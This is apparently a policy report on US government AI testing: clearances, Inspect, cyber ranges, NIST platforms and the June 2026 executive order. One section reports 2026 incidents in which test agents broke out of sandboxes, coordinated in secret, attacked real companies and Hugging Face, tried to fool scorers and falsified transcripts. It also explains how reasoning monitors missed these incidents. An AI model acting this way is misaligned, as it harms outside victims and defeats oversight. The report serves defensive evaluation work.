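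Staff borrowed from the national laboratories have no stake in the result. Many already hold a Q clearance, which the Department of Energy recognises at all its sites, so a Livermore scientist with a reason to see the material could join a test at Los Alamos without a new investigation. The contractors that run the laboratories also aren't bound by the federal salary scale. No other group is nearly as well qualified on nuclear questions. But a physicist who rarely works with AI agents may get poor results from a model and wrongly conclude that it knows little, and the laboratories will usually put weapons work ahead of AI testing.

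The third possibility is to divide the work. Uncleared engineers, including foreigners where the law allows, could build the agents and practise on unclassified questions that resemble the classified ones. A smaller cleared team would then run the finished software on a classified system. If only six of the 20 evaluators needed clearances, the centre would have fewer than one person waiting on average, assuming 25% turnover and 148 days per clearance.

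Divided teams have trouble diagnosing failures. If the model does well on the open questions and badly on the classified ones, the engineers who built the agent can't read the transcripts to find out why. The cleared team may blame the model for a software fault. At least two or three of the six would therefore have to be strong AI engineers, the people the government finds hardest to recruit.

For most tests, a divided team with borrowed laboratory specialists is still the best of these arrangements. It uses the weapons scientists for judgements that only they can make, and it lets new engineers do useful work within weeks. H.R. 9363's 15 special posts would be enough for the small group who have to understand both sides, if the centre filled them with engineers willing to go through clearance rather than with senior managers.

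## Shared test software and keeping tests isolated

If uncleared engineers build a test and a cleared team runs it on classified questions, both groups need the same software, or they can't compare their results. Governments can use the software Britain has given away since 2024, but they have to build their own isolation around it. In 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people during hacking tests run by two developers and by the British institute.

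### What Inspect does

Inspect is a Python package with an MIT licence (UK AISI, *inspect-ai 0.3.224*, 2026), which lets anyone copy, change and run the code. A national laboratory could therefore install it on a closed network without the British government's permission.

An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the tasks, usually with the right answers. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model, which may be a single prompt or an agent that works for hours. The scorer checks whether the answer is right. A team can change one part and keep the others, for example by running a better agent on the same tasks to see how much the first agent limited the model's performance.

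UK AISI's Inspect software includes tools that let a model run commands, write programs, edit text, search the web and operate a computer. It can also run companies' own agents, such as Claude Code, so government testers don't have to rely on agents they built themselves.

### One hacking task, step by step

To test whether a model can break into a badly configured web server, testers can hide a secret string of characters, called a flag, on the server. The model proves it got in by returning the flag.

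1. A tester writes the instructions for the model, records the flag, chooses the tools and sets a limit on time or tokens.
2. Inspect starts a sandbox, a set of isolated virtual computers. One is the agent's workstation and another is the target.
3. Inspect sends the instructions to the model, which replies with a command it wants to run, such as a scan of the target.
4. Inspect runs the command on the workstation and sends the output back to the model. This exchange may repeat hundreds of times.
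5. The attempt ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit.
6. The scorer compares the answer with the flag, and Inspect saves the messages, commands and results in a log.

Only the model's commands run in the sandbox. The model itself can run on a developer's servers or a government computer, and Inspect passes text between the model and the sandbox. The sandbox therefore doesn't need an internet connection, even when the model is in a company's data centre.

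Testers use the log to find out whether the model failed or a tool crashed. They also need it to check successes, because an agent may have found the flag somewhere other than the target. Inspect can use another model to mark written answers, which software can't compare with a fixed string. Specialists can then check a sample.

Apollo Research dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect. The AI Security Institute also helped to create Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 ready-made tests. A London non-profit now maintains the collection and accepts code only from people it has approved in advance, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*. This is a sensible precaution because governments may run the code next to unreleased models.

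### Practice networks

Evaluators use a cyber range to test how well an AI system can attack an organisation, which is much harder than breaking into one server. A cyber range is a simulated network with many computers, accounts and weaknesses that an attacker has to exploit in sequence.

The British institute's best-known range is the 32-step company network on which it also tested Kimi K3. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting completed steps lets testers compare models that never finish the whole range.

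It can also explain a failure. In "Cooling Tower", a range that imitates an industrial site, Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computers, so testers learned little about its skill with industrial equipment. By mid-May a Mythos model had finished Cooling Tower in about three of ten attempts and the company network in six of ten, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. The rise from three to six on the company network is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The first success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, because one success shows that a model can do it.

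Ranges use a lot of computing power. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when the institute let it use 100 million tokens in one attempt. Ten such attempts would use a billion tokens and take nearly six days on the single server in the earlier worked example.

These ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute expects undefended networks to become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models. A defended range costs more to build, and its defenders must behave the same way for every model or the scores won't be comparable.

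### Why testers keep questions secret

Developers may train on public questions, as the American centre suspected when Chinese models did worse on its private tests. An agent can also look up a public test while taking it. In the incidents of 2026, after OpenAI's agents reached the internet, some read the paper and code for ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, and worked out how to calculate the flags.

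OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), so agents could have raised their score by up to 22 percentage points without gaining any skill.

Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the target's flaw in the way the task required. An agency with a private test has to find such faults itself, ideally by paying people other than the task writers to attempt the tasks.

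### NIST's platform of July 2026

On 27 July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform for tests on undisclosed data. Its first three tests concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, not weapons or hacking, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes the platform as focused on safety.

Participation is voluntary. Some participants provide a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and others provide models. NIST runs every model on the same data and publishes the scores and margins of error on a leaderboard (NIST, 2026). Data owners find out which models suit their work without giving the data to an AI company, and developers can compare their models fairly with competitors'.

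AITE opened with results from one model. NIST cautions in its *FAQs* that scores on AITE's small set of tasks may not predict how a model does on new ones. NIST plans to expand AITE in four undated phases to hundreds of tests and to sensitive but unclassified government data. AITE fits the Senate bills' definition of a testbed, and it could become a good place to test AI for ordinary government work. To test for dangerous capabilities, it would need classified data, different specialists and a way to keep some scores off the public leaderboard.

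In August NIST also published a draft guide for organisations that want to design their own tests. It sets out a four-stage method called the TEVV-Athlon Framework, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### DualChem

DualChem, which Scale AI and the NIST centre developed under a CRADA, comes closer to what security agencies need. Experts chose its 600 questions, which cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic, and their answers could be used for good or harm, whereas most earlier tests asked models for something plainly harmful.

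Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically got about 50% of the answers right, and the best got about 67%, as FedScoop reported. With 600 questions, the margin of error on the top score is about four percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.038

Two models a few points apart could therefore easily change places on a fresh set of questions.

The findings on refusals matter more for safety. Models' assessments of how serious a question was often differed from experts', and models usually answered even after identifying a possible harmful use. Scale expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A developer could use this result to retrain a model, whereas an accuracy of 67% doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. Scale also hopes DualChem will indicate how much a model helps a novice, but that would require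 a study with novices and a comparison group.

Scale also works for private companies, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of it in 2025. The government therefore has to trust Scale to keep the questions from those customers and from Meta.

### What agencies and countries can share

Sharing software costs almost nothing, and a common log format lets one agency check another's failed runs. Sharing secret questions is riskier. If each organisation that holds a test has a 3% chance of leaking it in a given year, ten organisations together have a 26% chance of at least one leak.

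One way around this is to share test results without sharing the questions. NIST is working with OpenMined, a non-profit whose software lets an outsider send a program to whoever holds the sensitive data. The holder runs the program and returns only approved results. NIST hopes this will satisfy both developers who want to protect their models and owners who want to protect their data.

Inspect can be moved easily into a classified network, but its logs and scores can't leave until a classification reviewer has checked them. Even a bug report may quote a secret test question, so the cleared team would have to reproduce the bug with a harmless question before engineers outside the network could fix it.

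Allies also face limits on sharing tests. A 1958 agreement lets American and British weapons scientists exchange some nuclear weapons information, but it doesn't automatically cover AI evaluators. The two countries' AI institutes can run the same hacking range and compare scores, but they would have to go through the weapons agencies to share a test of nuclear weapons knowledge.

A fault in a shared test can also affect every developer that uses it. Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers, accidentally gave models access to the internet during testing. CyberScoop reported that the models came from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The problem came from a single test scenario, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

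### How agents in tests reached real systems

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) lists isolation, simulation, instrumentation, supervision and evidence capture as the functions of a test environment. Inspect supplies much of the simulation and the records. Isolation and supervision were the main weak points in the 2026 incidents.

| | OpenAI's own tests | Anthropic's tests at Irregular | British institute's test |
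|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Forbidden | Forbidden, but open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Scale | About 700 agents in the main attack | Seven runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Main targets | Hugging Face and OpenAI itself | Several companies | An open-source project and its maintainers |
| How staff found out | Security alerts, after missed warnings | A review of old transcripts | General network monitoring |

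OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software from an internal service that was online. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to exchange messages and reach the outside world. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

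Impossible tasks drove much of this behaviour. The 198 tasks no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI also had several chances to stop the tests earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents overloaded the software service. Engineers rebuilt it and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July.

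METR's account is detailed but has limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. Three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR's exact counts are therefore less certain than its general findings. Those findings match OpenAI's own account, but this isn't fully independent confirmation because OpenAI drew on METR's work.

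Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes agents that reached real systems without having to break out of their test environment. The agents had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. A third model broke into a company's systems but stopped when it realised that they were real.

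In July Anthropic blamed these incidents mostly on the faulty set-up. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* was more critical of the models. It reported a fourth case, from January, and found that Anthropic's models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and were willing to cause harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed the test with clearer signs that it wasn't a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

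In the first set of tests that Anthropic reviewed, six of 141,006 runs involved break-ins, or about one in 23,500. Even at that low rate, the ten-attempt test in the earlier example, with its 10,000 runs, would have about a one in three chance of at least one break-in. The estimate is rough because four of the six runs involved attacks on the same company.

The rate of unauthorised actions was far higher in the British test, where agents had open internet access and a hard task. The figures in UK AISI's *Incident Report* imply that nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol included such actions. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

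In the worst incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. The institute hadn't told agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need the instruction. Some prompts also contained mistakes that led agents to believe there was no permitted solution.

### A boundary that testers check

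Government evaluators usually want a model with fewer safeguards than the public gets, so their site needs stronger outer protection than an ordinary user does. OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same hacking test with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions than without them.

The safest default is no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to allow only a connection to the model and to check the configuration before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Passing this check doesn't prove the sandbox is secure, since OpenAI had tested its sandbox too. The site therefore needs a second barrier that still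 holds if the first fails.

A closed test may understate what a model can do, because real attackers download tools. Testers can reduce this problem by copying approved tools into the sandbox beforehand. Using a fresh copy for each run and deleting it afterwards is much safer than using a shared service with its own internet connection.

A classified network has no internet connection, so an agent that escaped its sandbox couldn't attack a public website, but it might reach intelligence files or weapons simulations on the network. A classified testbed therefore needs its own boundary inside the network, and another between the agent's sandbox and the machine that holds the model weights.

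Testers should tell a model not to use the internet, as Anthropic recommends, instead of claiming that it has no access. If the claim is false, the model may conclude that the real systems it finds are part of the exercise. Testers should also confirm that every task has a permitted solution.

### Monitoring and stopping a run

People can't read everything that agents write, so most of the monitoring has to be automatic. The ten-billion-token test would produce about 7.5 billion words, which would take one person about 250 working years to read at 250 words a minute.

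Besides monitoring the model's reasoning, a test site needs a separate record of network traffic, stored where the agents can't alter it. When Anthropic tried its newest reasoning-only monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Monitoring traffic is simplest when internet access is blocked, because any attempt to connect to an outside address is then a reason to stop the run.

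OpenAI and Anthropic say their current monitors would have caught most of these incidents in time. Those results are probably optimistic, because both companies already knew what to look for.

Someone also needs the authority to act on an alarm. The British institute ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents had by then been misbehaving for up to three days. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a test if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. But 700 agents do 350 hours of work in half an hour, so the most serious alarms should stop a run automatically. Anthropic's new system does this, blocking the action before it runs.

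When NIST tests a model on a national laboratory's computer, the agreement should let either side stop the run without the other's approval. At a classified site, at least one person on call at night needs the clearance to read any alerts.

### A duty to report

Victims may not notice an attack. When Anthropic warned the first two companies it reached, neither had detected the break-in. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August. The British institute found its problem on 28 July and told OpenAI six days later. A developer might want to know sooner, because other testers could be running the same model.

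The law on reporting security incidents has gaps. European rules may not cover the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI never meant to release that model, and government evaluators often work with unreleased models too. American agencies must report security incidents to CISA, and major ones to Congress, but Congress wrote those rules mainly for attacks on government systems, not attacks that start from them.

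A testbed should therefore have a written rule requiring it to promptly tell the victim, the developer and an outside authority. The rule should cover contractors, whose mistakes the agency might not otherwise hear about. Classified sites also need an unclassified form of notice that officials have approved in advance, so that a company under attack doesn't have to wait for someone to review the transcript.

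## The move to classified testing under the June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's codebreaking and hacking agency, the leading role in testing AI models for hacking ability. Four weeks earlier, NIST's centre had announced testing agreements with three more developers. The order doesn't mention those agreements and gives NIST only an advisory role.

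Officials had considered going further than the final order. In the spring, the White House cyber director's office discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI that governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Under an earlier draft of the order, developers would also have been asked for 90 days of access to new models, rather than the 30 in the final version, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

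### What the order requires

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up "a classified benchmarking process" and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process was to measure the hacking abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

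The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult White House officials and CISA. The grammar suggests that the phrase refers to the choice of threshold, but the think tank IAPS reads it as the decision on whether each model is covered. Either way, the NSA helps write the test, and its director makes the final decision on what counts as a dangerous result.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model "to other trusted partners". These partners would probably include companies such as banks and power suppliers, which could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The public would get the model after these partners.

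Thirty days would be a big improvement on the week or less that British testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With four servers, evaluators could finish the ten-billion-token test in about two weeks, and specialists could spend the rest of the month investigating odd results. But "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer could offer much less.

The NSA must run the benchmark on a model to determine whether it is covered, so evaluators need some access before the formal access period starts. The order sets no time for this first check, so a developer that asked late would have to delay its launch or accept a rushed answer.

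The order leaves a bigger gap for models that a company never plans to release, because it ties the access period to a planned release. OpenAI, for example, never meant to release the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 August, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the Treasury secretary about federal oversight of such models (Office of Senator Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

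Breaking Defense (2026) reported that companies can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, even though most of the system is voluntary. This is true for models already on sale or free to download, because the NSA can test them without asking anyone. To test a model before release, the NSA still needs the developer's cooperation.

### Voluntary testing and compulsory withdrawal

The order rules out mandatory licences or approval for new models. Later in June, however, the administration cited security concerns and forced Anthropic to disable a new model, Sy and Hudgins report in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. The Department of Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit group filed in a lawsuit against the government. The White House then asked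 OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI decided to release it in stages, Axios reported.

A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model now has to consider that officials might stop the launch if a result worries them. The government could also act against a model after release, so refusing to take part doesn't remove the risk. But the developer might well prefer to launch first and dispute any government action afterward.

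### The facilities the order assumes

The order doesn't name a building, computer or laboratory for the tests. Agencies have to pay for the work from existing budgets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

A classified benchmark needs nearly every part of a testbed, including a copy of the model on a classified network, a simulated target and staff with security clearances. Of the three agencies in charge, only the NSA is publicly known to have tested a frontier model in a classified setting. The Treasury's expertise is mainly in finance, and CISA had lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

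NSPM-11, the national security memorandum that President Trump signed three days after the order, could supply some of the missing hardware. The White House told officials to plan new high-security AI computing facilities along with the proposed test range. By early October, the NSA and the director of national intelligence were due to submit standard methods for testing AI, and security agencies were to start exchanging models across their secure enclaves. These measures mainly serve agencies that want to use AI, so evaluators would still have to compete for the machines. Congress would also have to fund the new facilities.

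Section 3 doesn't name the Department of Energy, whose laboratories are central to the Senate's testbed bills. Leaving the department out is reasonable for a hacking test, but it means the classified benchmark doesn't cover nuclear, chemical or biological risks.

The Congressional Research Service also warns that federal systems containing sensitive details about models could attract attackers. A network that held several companies' unreleased weights would be one of the most valuable targets in the government.

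### What remained for NIST's centre

| Task under Section 3 | Who is in charge | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Classified hacking benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Final determination | Director of the NSA | Not named |
| Voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developers and the federal government | Not named |

The centre kept its agreements with developers, its work on chemistry and biology, and its tests of Chinese models. Its routine may not have changed much at first. People familiar with the framework expected it to mirror evaluations already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

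It is less clear what happened to the centre's publications. On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the centre resume publishing, but his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the newspaper as its source, so it doesn't independently confirm the pause.

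Any pause was short or partial. In July the centre published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and, with the British institute, its findings on Kimi K3. In November it published draft guidance on uplift studies. A ban limited to American models would have made little visible difference, because all the model assessments the centre had published since it became CAISI focused on Chinese models.

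Senator Budd based his case for publication on CAISI's assessments of Chinese models. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he argued that the centre's reports on DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe products and give other researchers something to build on. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two agencies to work together.

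The centre's director resigned in July, the second to leave since April. The centre took its new name, CAISSI, after President Trump's "super intelligence" order of 29 September, which the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* describes.

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Department of Commerce, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. The three officials' names weren't public, and it is unclear whether they have since moved.

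The move could help the centre get its findings to decision-makers. But three senior people are a lot for such a small office to lose. Companies have trusted NIST partly because it is neither a regulator nor a political office, and they may be more guarded with officials who answer directly to the White House. In the same month, Trump made Jay Clayton his AI czar, so the director of national intelligence now also coordinates AI policy.

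### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. It would not disclose the contents. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified", the government didn't have to "broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details.

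The framework should settle how the government protects a developer's secrets, guards against insiders and chooses trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a partner. This matters to the British institute because the order gives the US government access before "other trusted partners". The 17-day interruption of British access in September is consistent with the US getting access first, although British access was voluntary and didn't depend on the order.

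Five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand complained of "opaque" standards, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) shows that they addressed their letter of 3 August to six cabinet and White House officials, but not to the director of the NSA. MeriTalk reported that the senators wanted Congress to write the process into law. A law could make the rules public and keep them in force under the next president, which an executive order can't guarantee.

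On 1 September Protect Democracy sued the national cyber director's office, the White House science office and the Departments of Commerce and the Treasury under the Freedom of Information Act. The group wants the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the programme, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It also wants a court to stop the agencies from withholding unclassified records, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*.

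Protect Democracy has a stronger case for obtaining the framework than the benchmark, which is classified. The order doesn't classify the framework, and the act's exemption for business secrets mostly doesn't cover rules written by officials. The government would have difficulty defending the use of the exemption for internal deliberations to withhold a finished document that it has shown to outside companies.

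A week later, more than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked for the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). They supported government testing in principle. In their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they praised the administration's efforts to advance AI safely before asking for the framework. The White House still hadn't released it on 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported.

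Secrecy is easier to justify for some parts of the system than for others. Publishing the hacking tasks would ruin the test. Publishing the exact threshold might reveal what the NSA finds difficult, and a developer could tune a model to score just below that threshold. These arguments don't apply to the confidentiality rules or the conditions for becoming a trusted partner, which companies that weren't invited to the briefing need to see to decide sensibly whether to join the programme.

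Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests, as a compromise, that the government keep the tests classified but publish a simpler measure of computing power or capability that triggers a review. Developers would then know when to call the government. Export controls on hardware already use public measures such as processor speed. A computing threshold would need frequent updates, though, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

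### Whether a spy agency should run the tests

For testing models' hacking ability, the NSA has cleared staff, classified computers and long experience of breaking into well-defended systems, which NIST would need years to match. If a model finds a new way into a common type of router, NIST's testers could confirm that the attack works, but the NSA might also know whether foreign hackers already use it and how many defended networks it would open.

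The same experience creates a conflict of interest. The NSA spies by exploiting flaws in software, so it may want to keep a flaw secret when the software's maker would want to fix it. The government has a process for weighing such choices, but that process is also largely secret. Foreign customers may also be reluctant to buy a model that an American intelligence agency has had for a month. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that such an opaque system undermines public trust in the United States and abroad.

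The strongest argument for putting NIST in charge of testing is its range of expertise. Its centre can bring together specialists in biology, chemistry and weapons through the TRAINS Taskforce, while the NSA has no special knowledge of viruses. It can also publish methods that other laboratories can check. But it has kept most of its results on American models private, so putting it in charge wouldn't automatically make testing open.

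The centre's weakness is its limited capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require the centre to evaluate every frontier model before release, but would let developers release a model if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the rule would only work as well as the centre's staff and tools allowed. It also notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

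The NSA should run the classified hacking tests, because a second classified team at NIST would compete for the same scarce experts. But the NSA doesn't have to decide alone what score counts as dangerous, or keep the rules for companies secret. NIST could write and publish those rules and remain the developers' first point of contact, so that a company with a new model wouldn't have to negotiate separately with each agency that wanted to test it.

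### Research centres as independent assessors

On 9 October Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed a way to check the NSA's work while keeping it classified. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), she recommends using federally funded research and development centres, which are run by universities, non-profits and other contractors. Los Alamos and Livermore are examples, but Liu names four with experience of military or intelligence computing, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University.

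The NSA and the other agencies would still write the benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to one of the centres, whose staff would run the test on isolated, secure computers. For each standard, they would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it didn't, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA's director would then make the final decision with an outside record of the evidence. Liu bases this arrangement on the federal system for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors examine the service and officials decide whether to accept the risk.

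The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost at roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The centres would start with 15 to 30 evaluations a year and need 38 to 58 staff-years of work: 20 to 30 for evaluations, 12 to 18 for secure test systems and 6 to 10 for reports. These figures are starting points for planning, and the Defense Department would have to produce a proper estimate.

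The middle of each range gives the cost of one evaluation:

$35 million ÷ 22.5 ≈ $1.6 million

Staff would take up much of this. The Institute for Progress uses a figure of $350,000 per person for NIST's centre. At that rate, 38 to 58 people would cost about $13 million to $20 million a year. Congress lets the Defense Department buy no more than 6,053 staff-years from its research centres each year. The proposal needs less than 1% of that, but the department might have to give up other studies to stay within the limit.

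Developers can't influence the assessors by threatening to take their business elsewhere, because the government funds the centres and restricts their outside work. The centres are less independent of the government than of developers. The NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which would therefore be checking its own sponsor. All four would also apply a benchmark that the NSA had helped to write. They could catch a badly configured model or a scoring mistake, but they might have no power to change a threshold that was too high. Liu accepts that the centres aren't perfectly insulated but argues that they would still be better than having the NSA check its own work.

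Her main reason for not using NIST's centre is that its budget and staff are too small to keep up with a 30-day schedule. This is less convincing because the research centres would need new money too. The low estimate for their first year is three times what Congress gave NIST's centre for fiscal 2026. The better reason is that the research centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, which take time to acquire even with more money.

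Liu would instead have NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners after public comment. A company would have to show what it would use a model for, how it would protect the model, and that the benefit to critical infrastructure matched its own commercial gain. It would also have to keep records of its use. The work would cost about $2.5 million up front and less than $1 million a year afterwards. This is the easiest part of the proposal to adopt because it needs no classified information. It would also let small utilities find out whether they qualify.

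Two other plans would leave more of the work to civilian agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* describes a new research centre for the Department of Commerce that could recruit from the same pool as AI companies. The centre would cover AI measurement in general, but it would probably take years to acquire the secure rooms and clearances that the existing centres have. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly write a scale of AI hazards and publish it within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as well as hacking, and would set required safeguards for each level, as biosafety levels do for laboratories.
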